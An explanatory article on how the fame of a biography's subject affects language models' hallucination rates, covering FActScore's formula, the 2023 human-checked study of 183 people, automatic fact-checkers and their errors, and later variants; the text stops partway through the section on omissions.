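# Hallucination rates in language model biographies and how they depend on the subject's fame

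## What a biography's hallucination rate measures

When a language model writes a person's biography from memory, the share of false claims depends strongly on how well known the person is. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023), the first large study in which people checked such biographies claim by claim, found that Wikipedia supported on average 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people and 16% of its claims about the least known.

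A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process on the longer text. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study were about 155 words long, so each took about 200 repetitions.

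The model does not look anything up during that procedure. It relies on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine the probabilities, and "memory" here means only what those weights allow it to reproduce. If the text so far ends with "was born in", a place or a date has to come next, whether or not the training text contained the right one. A birthplace based on a single passing mention reads the same as one based on ten thousand. Fluent, specific statements that have no basis are usually called hallucinations.

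Developers and users can influence the output in several ways. The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. Min and colleagues used "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. Prompting means rewording that request or adding instructions to it, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Retrieval means finding documents about the person, usually with a search engine, and placing them in the prompt. The model can then copy from these documents, so its error rate depends on the search and the copying as much as on the weights. Rates obtained with and without retrieval therefore measure different things, even when both are called hallucination rates.

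### Splitting a biography into claims

A generated biography often mixes true and false statements, even within a single sentence. In the 2023 data, a ChatGPT sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Some evaluations at the time added a label for partial support, but annotators tend to disagree about when it applies because the judgment is subjective. Others failed the whole passage for one error, so a text with two thirds of its information supported scored zero, the same as a text with a tenth supported.

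Min and colleagues used the atomic fact as their unit, a short statement that carries one piece of information and is commonly called a claim. They defined a text's factual precision as the share of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports, and they used English Wikipedia as that source.

To illustrate the counting with an invented example, suppose a language model writes, "Marta Elvik, born in 1931, was a Norwegian chemist who taught in Bergen and won the Lindqvist Medal, a Swedish prize for chemistry." Suppose also that Elvik's Wikipedia article describes a Norwegian chemist, born in 1913, who taught in Bergen, and mentions no medal.

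| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marta Elvik was born in 1931. | Not supported (the article gives 1913) |
| She was Norwegian. | Supported |
| She was a chemist. | Supported |
| She taught in Bergen. | Supported |
| She won the Lindqvist Medal. | Not supported (the article has no such award) |
| The Lindqvist Medal is a Swedish prize for chemistry. | Irrelevant |

The 2023 annotators used the last label, irrelevant, for claims like the one about the medal. That claim may well be true, but it is in the biography only because of the unsupported claim before it, and it gives no information about Elvik. They also used the label for text about a different person, as when a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes.

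Three of the six claims are supported, so the sentence's precision is 50%. Its hallucination rate is also 50% if every unsupported claim counts as an error. Excluding the irrelevant claim leaves two errors among five claims, a rate of 40%.

### The FActScore formula

A score for a model needs many biographies. Write $M_x$ for the text that model $M$ produces for prompt $x$, $A_y$ for the list of atomic facts in a biography $y$, and $C$ for the knowledge source. The precision of one biography is

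$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. The FActScore of the model is the average of this quantity over the set of prompts $X$, restricted to the prompts that the model answered:

$$\text{FActScore}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,[\,f(M_x)\mid M_x\text{ responds}\,]$$

FActScore averages precision over biographies, not claims, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. If Elvik's six claims were a complete biography with 50% precision, and a second biography had 27 supported claims out of 30 (90%), the FActScore would be 70%. Pooling all 36 claims would give 83%.

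The condition "responds" excludes abstentions, in which a model declines to write about a person, typically with an apology and a statement that it has no information. Abstentions therefore don't affect the score. Irrelevant claims lower it, as the published ChatGPT figures confirm. Averaged over all prompts, 50.0% of the outcome was supported claims, 27.5% unsupported claims, 8.3% irrelevant claims and 14.2% abstentions. Dividing 50.0 by the 85.8% of prompts that ChatGPT answered gives its FActScore of 58.3%.

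The corresponding hallucination rate is 41.7%. Setting the irrelevant claims aside gives about 35.5% from the same labels, and counting only the unsupported claims while keeping the abstentions in the denominator gives 27.5%. All three would be fair descriptions of the same biographies, so a hallucination rate is hard to compare with any other unless its counting rule is stated.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The third is a simplification, since a birth year that is off by one counts as much as an invented criminal conviction. The first two hold better for biographies than for most kinds of text, because biographies consist largely of names, dates, places and offices, on which Wikipedia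 is fairly consistent.

A correct statement counts as an error if it is missing from Wikipedia, which probably happens more often with people whose articles are short. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people, they found support for three. The sample is small, but it suggests that gaps in Wikipedia account for only a small part of the fall from 80% to 16%.

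A FActScore in a later paper may follow either the formula above or the software's default settings, so readers need to find out which. The code that Min (2023) released penalizes any biography with fewer than ten claims by multiplying its score by $e^{1-10/n}$, where $n$ is the number of claims. For six claims the factor is 0.51, which lowers Elvik's 50% to 26%. The program also reports the score without this penalty, so an author can choose either. Its detection of abstentions is off by default. Unless the user turns it on or blanks out the refusals beforehand, a refusal that contains a few checkable phrases can enter the average as a biography with a very low score.

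### Measuring fame

Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count how much of it concerned a given person. Instead, they use views of the person's Wikipedia page or the number of times the person is mentioned in some large body of text. Mentions are closer to what a model could have learned from, whereas page views reflect public curiosity. The two measures can differ widely. A contestant on a television show may draw a hundred thousand readers to a four-paragraph page, while a nineteenth-century botanist may be mentioned in hundreds of articles about plants even though hardly anyone opens his own page.

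Min and colleagues took both numbers, counting mentions in Wikipedia itself, and used the larger one for each person. They did this because software that matches names to people sometimes fails, and page titles do not always agree between data sets. Either fault makes a well-known person look obscure. Taking the larger number guards against this, but it puts two different units on one scale. They then sorted people into five popularity bands.

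| Band | Larger of Wikipedia mentions and page views |
|---|---|
| Very rare | under 100 |
| Rare | 100 to 999 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| Frequent | 10,000 to 99,999 |
| Very frequent | 100,000 and above |

Each limit is ten times the one before it, so two people in the same band may differ almost tenfold in page views. The paper gives no time window for these views, so placing somebody in a band from a current view count is risky. "Very rare" is also a relative term, since everyone in the sample has a Wikipedia article and nearly everyone alive does not.

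The researchers crossed the five bands with four groups of countries by citizenship and sampled evenly from the resulting twenty categories, which gave them 183 people, or roughly 37 per band. Even sampling is the right design for comparing bands, but it means that ChatGPT's overall score of 58.3% describes a population with as many barely known people as very famous ones. The people users actually ask about are presumably distributed quite differently.

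### How the sample and the refusals move the average

Two bands are enough to show the size of the effect. Let a model reach 80% precision on famous people and 16% on obscure ones, and let $p$ be the share of famous people among the biographies that it writes. Its average precision is

$$80p+16(1-p)=16+64p$$

With equal numbers of famous and obscure people, $p$ is 0.5 and the average is 48%. If 90% of the people are famous, the average is 73.6%. The model performs the same on each group in both tests, so the 25.6-point difference comes entirely from the choice of names. Two published averages are comparable only if their samples have a similar mix, and even a large gap between two models may be due almost entirely to different mixes. Reporting a separate score for each fame band avoids this problem.

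Refusals affect the average through the same formula. Suppose the model is asked about 50 famous people and 50 obscure ones, and it declines to write about 25 of the obscure ones, chosen without regard to how well it would have done. It writes 75 biographies, 50 of them about famous people, so $p$ rises to two thirds and the average rises to 58.7%, even though no biography has improved. If the model had declined all 50 obscure people, it would have scored 80%.

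The gain is real. If each biography contains 30 claims, the 25 refusals keep 630 unsupported claims from the reader along with 120 supported ones, and many readers would accept that trade. But the higher score does not show that the model has become more accurate about obscure people, since its precision on those it still writes about remains 16%. If an evaluator penalised refusals by scoring each as zero, the average would fall to 44%, below the 48% of the model that answered everything. This rule has the opposite fault, because it rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

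A reader therefore needs three numbers: the precision, the response rate (the share of people about whom the model agreed to write) and the claim count (the average number of atomic facts in a biography). Min and colleagues recommend reporting them together, and the released software prints all three. In the refusal example, the precision rises while the response rate falls from 100% to 75%, so a reader who sees both figures can tell that the model wrote about fewer people.

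The claim count reveals a less obvious form of abstention, in which the model writes about the person but leaves out whatever it is likely to get wrong. A biography that stops after nationality, profession and best-known work can be almost entirely correct and nearly useless. A biography with 7 supported claims out of 8 has a precision of 87.5%. One with 28 out of 40 has a precision of only 70%, but it contains four times as many supported claims, along with 12 unsupported ones. In the 2023 study, automatic checkers gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT about the same precision, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. Even together, precision and claim count do not show which facts are missing. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it.

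## The 2023 human-checked study of 183 people

Min and colleagues tested three commercial systems. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both OpenAI models from late 2022, wrote from memory. PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine, so it could look people up before writing about them. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the older systems' scores remain a useful historical baseline because paid fact-checkers labelled every claim, whereas many later figures come from automatic checkers.

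### How the fact-checkers worked

The researchers drew the 183 people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They crossed the popularity bands with four regions: North America; Europe and the Middle East; Asia and the Pacific; and Latin America and Africa. Each of the 20 combinations has about nine people, which is enough to compare whole bands but far too few to draw conclusions about, say, little-known Africans.

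InstructGPT split each of the three systems' biographies into claims, and human annotators then revised the splits. The annotators divided claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so InstructGPT split too finely more often than too coarsely.

A second group of annotators did the labelling. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour qualification test, and they earned $15 to $25 an hour. Each task covered the three systems' biographies of the same person and took about 25 minutes. The cost was $4 per biography.

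The annotators could consult any Wikipedia article, not only the subject's, but they could not use other websites or their own knowledge. They had to mark half-truths as not supported. For example, Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced but later remarried, so the claim that they divorced counted as not supported unless a later sentence mentioned the remarriage. The annotators had more leeway on matters of judgment. They could accept that a film was an actor's breakthrough if Wikipedia showed it to be one of the important films of the actor's career.

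Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two people labelling at random, in the proportions of the final data, would agree on about 39% of InstructGPT's claims and 55% of PerplexityAI's. PerplexityAI's biographies were therefore harder to judge, compared with InstructGPT's, than the raw percentages suggest.

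Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were open to interpretation and 21% to annotators' mistakes. One disputed claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, and he patented a metal detector in 1931, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier.

A later re-check raises a larger doubt about the labels. In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei ran an automatic checker based on Google Search over about 16,000 of the claims. The checker agreed with the human label 72% of the time, and it was right in 76 of a random sample of 100 disagreements. These figures imply that about a fifth of the human labels were wrong. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the 2023 annotators had to reject a true claim if Wikipedia did not contain it. Random labelling errors would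 shrink the measured gap between famous and obscure people, so they cannot explain why that gap is so large.

### Scores for the three systems

The last two rows of the table show the published shares of unsupported and irrelevant claims divided by each system's response rate, so they cover only the biographies that system wrote.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could search | No | No | Yes |
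| Response rate | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Words per biography | 111 | 155 | 151 |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Claims not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant claims | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

ChatGPT scored 15.8 points higher than InstructGPT, but it declined to write about one person in seven, while InstructGPT wrote about nearly everyone. Min and colleagues presume that the refusals helped ChatGPT's score, but the refusals cannot explain the whole lead. If ChatGPT had written about everybody and got every claim in the extra biographies wrong, its average would have fallen to 50.0%, still well above InstructGPT's 42.5%. ChatGPT also made about eight more claims per biography, so it did not gain its lead by writing less.

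ChatGPT lost 41.7 points, about 32.1 for unsupported claims and 9.7 for irrelevant ones (the sum differs because of rounding). An average biography of 35 claims has 20 that Wikipedia supports, about 11 that are unsupported, and three or four that are irrelevant.

Most of ChatGPT's irrelevant claims elaborate on an earlier unsupported claim, like the remark about the medal in the Elvik example, so one mistake can lose a biography credit for several claims. The annotators' instructions give the example of a biography of the actor Brad Johnson. It says that his first film was *Always*, directed by Steven Spielberg and released in 1989, and later adds that he also appeared in *Nam Angels*, which was in fact his first film. The claim about his debut is unsupported. The director and release date are irrelevant because they describe a film that the corrected sentence would not mention, and the later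 mention of *Nam Angels* is irrelevant because the corrected sentence would already include it. The biography loses credit for four claims, three of them true. A FActScore of 58.3% therefore does not mean that 41.7% of ChatGPT's claims were false.

### The fall from famous to little-known people

All three systems scored lower the less well known the subjects were. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% in the highest band to 16% in the lowest. In a biography of 35 claims, that would be about 28 supported claims for a person in the highest band and five or six for a person in the lowest.

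The 16% may rest on a small number of biographies, so its exact value is much less certain than the existence of a steep fall. ChatGPT declined to write about roughly 26 of the 183 people, and Min and colleagues give the response rate only for the whole sample, not for each band. If all 26 were in the lowest band, the most extreme case, only about 11 biographies would remain there. Even then, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the fall. Because scores must lie between 0 and 100%, averages of 16% across 11 biographies and 80% across 37 limit the standard error of the difference to about 13 points, and the observed difference is 64 points.

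ChatGPT's overall score of 58.3% gives each band the same weight, regardless of how often users ask about the people in it. The sample is also balanced by region, with a quarter of the people coming from Latin America and Africa, however often users ask about people from there. The study did not measure ChatGPT's score for the people users actually ask about.

### Why searching did not remove the errors

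Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia article, so PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by finding the right article and copying from it. It scored 71.5%, and its precision fell by half from the best-known to the least-known people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16%, a relative drop of 80%, so search reduced the effect of fame, but much of it remained. When whole sentences were scored instead of individual claims, PerplexityAI's drop was 64%.

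This result was unexpected because Kandpal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) and Mallen and colleagues' *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) had both found that retrieval made accuracy on short factual questions largely independent of how well known the subject was. A biography is a harder test because it needs many facts from the retrieved text, whereas a short question needs only one. PerplexityAI's biographies contained about 41 claims each, and any of them could come from the wrong page or be copied incorrectly.

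In 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, some sentences were irrelevant to the request and did not stem from an earlier mistake, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT and 1.3% for ChatGPT. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to PerplexityAI's tendency to copy search results directly, even when they were largely irrelevant. A search for an obscure name seems more likely to return pages about somebody else, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy for rarer subjects. However, the published figures do not show how these sentences were distributed across the rarity bands.

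The researchers took 30 random PerplexityAI claims that annotators had labelled "not supported" and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts a word, name, number or date | 10 | Eric Hacker was Pitcher of the Year (Wikipedia: Pitcher of the Week) |
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim in a less direct way | 3 | James II was William Waldegrave's grandfather (Wikipedia: the grandfather of an earlier James Waldegrave) |
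| Nothing on the relevant page supports the claim | 7 | Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (neither article mentions the other) |
| The claim is an opinion | 5 | Praise for Chadwick Boseman, copied from a journalist |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | Little information is available about Zamfir Arbore |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | A film brought Sajid Nadiadwala several debut awards (a table lists one) |
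| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* (the newspaper's article confirms it) |

The largest group consists of small alterations. In the Hacker example, PerplexityAI had the right person and the right league but changed a weekly award into an annual one. Such an error is hard to notice because everything around it is correct and a reader who follows the link will find an award with nearly the same name. The Boseman example is a different kind of failure, in which PerplexityAI stated as fact what Wikipedia quotes from a newspaper critic.

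In four of the 30 cases, the annotator or Wikipedia was at fault. If annotators had wrongly rejected 10% of all the claims they labelled not supported, correcting those labels would raise PerplexityAI's score by only about 1.2 points. However, 30 claims are too few to estimate that percentage precisely, and the researchers did not check for false claims that annotators had accepted. The table also leaves out most of PerplexityAI's shortfall, because the sample came only from unsupported claims, which lowered its score by 12.2 points, and not from irrelevant ones, which lowered it by 16.3.

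PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was correct.

### Why later claims are less reliable

In all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were significantly less accurate than claims near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested two likely reasons. Biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which appear more often in the training text than the details that follow. Errors may also propagate because the model generates each sentence from the text it has already written, so a wrong employer in the second sentence can lead to a wrong city in the third.

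Other researchers have since found the same decline in newer models, among them Tu (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how sharply correct claims give way to incorrect ones. Number the claims of a biography from $0$ to $N-1$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is supported and 0 if it is not. Their drift score is

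$$\max_k\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}s_i+\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}(1-s_i)\right)$$

For each possible dividing point $k$, the formula averages the share of supported claims before it with the share of unsupported claims after it. The score is the highest of these averages. A biography scores 1 if all its supported claims come before all its unsupported ones. In the paper's worked example, 88% of the claims before the dividing point are supported and 78% of those after it are unsupported, which gives 0.83.

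Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 0.78 over 500 biographies. GPT-4 also scored 0.78, and the InstructGPT model that Min and colleagues had tested scored 0.77. These scores exaggerate the pattern, because the formula uses the most favourable dividing point and so would usually give more than 0.5 even for claims in random order. Spataru and colleagues therefore compared each score with the scores of random reorderings, and found that the pattern was statistically significant in somewhat more than 40% of Llama 2's biographies.

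In 37% of the biographies, the dividing point fell within the first tenth of the claims. If Llama 2 had always stopped at the dividing point, its biographies would have shrunk from an average of 44 claims to 10, and precision would have risen from 45% to 82%. These figures imply that only about a third of the claims after that point were supported. Nobody could do this in practice, because finding the dividing point requires labels for all the claims.

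Neither result shows whether Min and colleagues' first or second explanation is correct. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the same 183 people. Its automatic checker used Google Search as well as Wikipedia, so its percentages can't be compared with the 2023 figures. Longer biographies were again less precise, with 94.5% of claims correct when the researchers asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500.

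To test whether errors propagate, Zhao and colleagues altered the facts in the first sentence of each biography (for instance, moving Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day) and had GPT-4o continue from the altered version.

| Precision | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

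The planted errors had almost no effect on what followed. Naturally occurring errors also had little effect. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no effect on later claims. The correlation was also about 0.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is more closely related to the 2023 ChatGPT.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the amount of preceding text was the cause. They asked for a section on the person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the career, and varied the length of the early-life section. The precision of the career section hardly changed, from 92.5% after about 100 words to 92.3% after about 400.

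The amount GPT-4o had to write on one topic did affect its accuracy. When it wrote 400 words on early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on the career, 86.0% of the claims were correct. When each of the two answers covered both topics, with 200 words on each, the figure was 88.3%, although the total length was the same. The researchers call this facts exhaustion, meaning that the model uses its more reliable information first and has to add details for which it has less basis when asked for more text on the same topic. This is close to the first of Min and colleagues' explanations. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can inspect GPT-4o's weights to see which facts it has left, and the difference is only 2.3 percentage points.

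Propagation may still have contributed to the decline measured in 2023, because under the labelling rules an early error could change how later statements were labelled. Once a biography contained an unsupported film role, the annotators marked true statements about that film as irrelevant, and such statements usually come later in the text. Zhao and colleagues had no irrelevant label, so their checker would have counted the same statements as correct.

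If the decline happens mainly because the model runs out of facts, it should begin sooner for people the model has learned little about. Spataru and colleagues' results by popularity band only partly fit this. Llama 2's drift scores formed a single bell-shaped cluster for very famous people, but began to separate into a high group and a low group for rarer people. Spataru and colleagues suggest that in the high group the model produced a few correct facts and then went wrong, while in the low group its information was so poor that it mixed correct and incorrect claims from the start.

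## How automatic checkers work and where they err on little-known people

Human fact-checking cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography, which is too expensive for anyone who wants to test every new model on several hundred people. So they wrote a program that estimates the FActScore automatically. Many later hallucination rates for biographies come from this program or from others that follow the same steps.

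### From biography to score

The program first uses InstructGPT to split the text into claims, giving it one sentence at a time along with worked examples. One example states that NASA selected the astronaut Michael Collins in 1963 as part of its third group of astronauts. The sample answer splits this into five claims, each a longer version of the one before, from "Collins became an astronaut" to the full statement with the year. A correct statement can therefore count as five correct claims, while a wrong year would make only one of the five false.

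For each claim, a search program picks the five most relevant passages, of at most 256 tokens each, from the person's Wikipedia article. A checking model receives these passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" The automatic checker then compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" or, if the developer doesn't disclose probabilities, looks for one of these words in the reply. Finally, it computes the share of accepted claims in each biography and averages these shares across the biographies.

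Min and colleagues tried two checking models: ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, a small open model from Meta with extra training on written instructions. Either can disregard the passages and answer from its own weights. Inst-LLaMA accepted the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" even when given passages to consult, although Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute the error to a strong association between the name and the nationality. Such errors are a particular problem for little-known people, because a model that writes a biography of Oboh after learning almost nothing about him will probably infer his nationality from his name, and a checker that makes the same inference will accept the claim.

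The researchers added a masked-word test to reduce these errors. It hides each token of the claim in turn, and a separate language model estimates the hidden token's probability by comparison with a body of text. The test accepts the claim if the average probability is high enough. It correctly rejected the claim about Oboh's nationality. The combined version of the checker accepts a claim only if both the checking model and the masked-word test accept it.

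Another design, which turned each claim into a question, made the opposite error by rejecting the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect. The model generated the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and then found the answer "Vice President", which is also correct but doesn't match "architect". The true-or-false question worked better for all three systems.

### Errors by system

Min and colleagues compared several versions with the human labels from their study of 183 people. The table gives the estimated FActScores in percent.

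| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Inst-LLaMA without passages | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages and masked-word test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT with passages and masked-word test | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
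| Random verdicts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The combined Inst-LLaMA checker differs from the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues report an error rate of less than 2%, which holds only if the user switches to another checker for PerplexityAI. They could make that choice because they had human labels for all three systems, but someone testing a new model normally has none.

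FActScore recommends running both the combined Inst-LLaMA checker and ChatGPT with retrieved passages, and reporting how closely their scores correlate. This is sensible, but a high correlation shows only that the checkers rank the models similarly, and both could still give scores that are ten points too high.

### Wrong verdicts behind a close average

Labeling claims true or false at random gives a score for InstructGPT that is 7.5 points off the human score, about half the error of Inst-LLaMA with passages. Random labels do well here because InstructGPT's true score is near 50%. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims offset each other in the average, so a checker can make many mistakes of both kinds and still produce nearly the right score.

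Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well each checker finds unsupported claims. They used the F1 score, which combines the percentage of rejected claims that really lack support with the percentage of unsupported claims that the checker rejects. On ChatGPT's biographies, the combined Inst-LLaMA checker scored 70.5, while ChatGPT with passages scored 80.2. Together, the F1 scores and the averages imply roughly these numbers of mistakes.

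| Per 100 claims in ChatGPT's biographies | Inst-LLaMA with passages and masked-word test | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 12 | 11 |
| All wrong verdicts | 24 | 15 |
| Error in the average | 0.4 points | 6.8 points |

The checker with the more accurate average score thus makes more mistakes. Its verdict on a single claim is poor evidence of whether the claim is true, even though its overall score for ChatGPT is almost exactly right.

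The cancellation also depends on the mix of true and false claims, which changes with fame. Let $s$ be the true share of supported claims, $r$ the share of supported claims that the checker rejects, and $a$ the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The measured precision is

$$s(1-r)+(1-s)a$$

The table implies that the combined Inst-LLaMA checker rejects about 21% of supported claims ($r$ ≈ 0.21) and accepts about 30% of unsupported ones ($a$ ≈ 0.30). If these rates were the same for everyone, a true precision of 80% would appear as 69%, and a true precision of 16% would appear as 38%. ChatGPT with passages would give about 80% and 37%. Either checker would more than double the score for the least-known people, because most claims about them are unsupported and the checker accepts some of these by mistake. The fall from 80% to 16% comes from human labels, so checker errors cannot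 have produced it, but a later study that relies on an automatic checker may well understate the fall.

The two rates probably vary with fame. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when supplied with retrieved passages, and found that in about 21 the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. A checker may need the whole article, for example, to establish that an actor did not appear in a film. This problem should be rarer for obscure people, since a short article fits into five passages, but guesses based on a name, as with Oboh, should be more common. The paper reports the estimator's errors by system and not by popularity band, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

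### The 500-person comparison and its reproduction

Min and colleagues used an automatic checker to score biographies that 12 models wrote of 500 more people, along with human-written biographies of the same people. Human checking would have cost about $26,000. The human-written biographies scored well above all the models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored well above the open models, and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

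The program still depended on InstructGPT to split the text, and the original LLaMA weights became hard to obtain. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced both with newer open models. They tested four candidates as checkers on the human-labelled data. Google's Gemma came closest to the human labels overall, with estimates of 48.8% for InstructGPT, 60.0% for ChatGPT and 67.3% for PerplexityAI. Olmo, a model with public training data, accepted far too many claims and gave 67.1%, 78.4% and 82.4%. But it split sentences well, so they used Olmo for the splitting and Gemma for the verdicts.

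They then rescored ten of the models from the 500-person comparison, five of which appear here.

| Model | ChatGPT as checker | Inst-LLaMA with masked-word test | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The new scores correlate with both older sets at more than 0.99, and the order of the models is the same except for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which are almost tied in the middle column. Yet ChatGPT's score for the same biographies differs by 25 points between the outer columns. Gemma's scores for ChatGPT and InstructGPT were slightly too high on the human-labelled data, so the low scores may come from how Olmo splits sentences. FActScores are comparable only when they come from the same checker, including the same splitting model.

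### Gaps in Wikipedia

Human annotators avoid many of the mistakes a program makes, but they had to reject true claims that were missing from Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia covers obscure people less thoroughly, this rule could in principle make a model appear less accurate about them even if it were equally accurate about everyone.

The evidence against this explanation comes from a search of the wider web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about people in the two lowest bands. Three of the claims turned out to be true. One was about the title of Hibo Wardere's memoir, which was missing from Wikipedia but appeared in Google Books. If a tenth of the unsupported claims about the least-known people are true, ChatGPT's precision for them rises by 8.4 points, from 16% to about 24%.

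Min and colleagues found only three true claims in a small sample of 30 unsupported ones. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 27%, which would put the corrected precision anywhere between 18% and 38%. The true uncertainty is larger, because several claims may concern the same person and a web search can miss facts recorded only in print. Still, precision for the least-known people would reach 80% only if about 76% of the unsupported claims were true, or 23 of the 30 in the sample.

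Other checkers use the web from the start. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) searches Google for each claim and gives a language model up to ten results. It also changes which claims count, extracting only verifiable ones and leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which aims to speed up the procedure, adds that a reliable external source should be able to confirm the claim.

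Even with web search, a checker may not find enough evidence to judge a claim. Human annotators compared 320 claims extracted from several kinds of text with the search results, and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true claim about somebody with little web coverage can easily be counted as unsupported.

### Two people with one name

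Automatic checkers can also score a biography too highly when two people share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, the name of both an Olympic swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. Given Wikipedia passages about both men, Llama 2 13B wrote about a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970 at Stanford University Hospital. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography's FActScore can be 100% even though no such person existed.

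Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups claims by the person a reader without outside knowledge would think they describe. It then links each group to a single Wikipedia article and checks the claims against only that article. In the example, such a reader would think all the claims were about one Hanley. If that group were linked to the swimmer's article, the date and place of death would fail the check.

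Researchers took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia and had models write biographies from five retrieved passages. Human annotators scored 100 biographies by each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | D-FActScore from automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

Llama 2 has a higher FActScore than Tulu but a lower D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama 2 copied the passages more faithfully but was worse at telling the people apart. Their automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the models in the same order but misses much of the error, giving Llama 2 a score eight points too high.

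These figures come from names chosen for their ambiguity and from biographies written with retrieval, so they don't show how common merged biographies are in ordinary use. The 2023 program has some protection against them because it retrieves passages only from the subject's own article. When the subject is obscure, a checker that searches the whole web is probably more likely to return results about a better-known namesake, which would raise the scores of little-known people and make the fame gradient look smaller.

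### Omissions

A model can raise its precision by leaving things out. VeriScore counters this with a measure that Song and colleagues took over from Wei's search-based checker. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in a biography and $P$ its precision. Recall, which stands for completeness, is $R=\min(S/K,1)$, where $K$ is a target number of claims. The score of the biography is

$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

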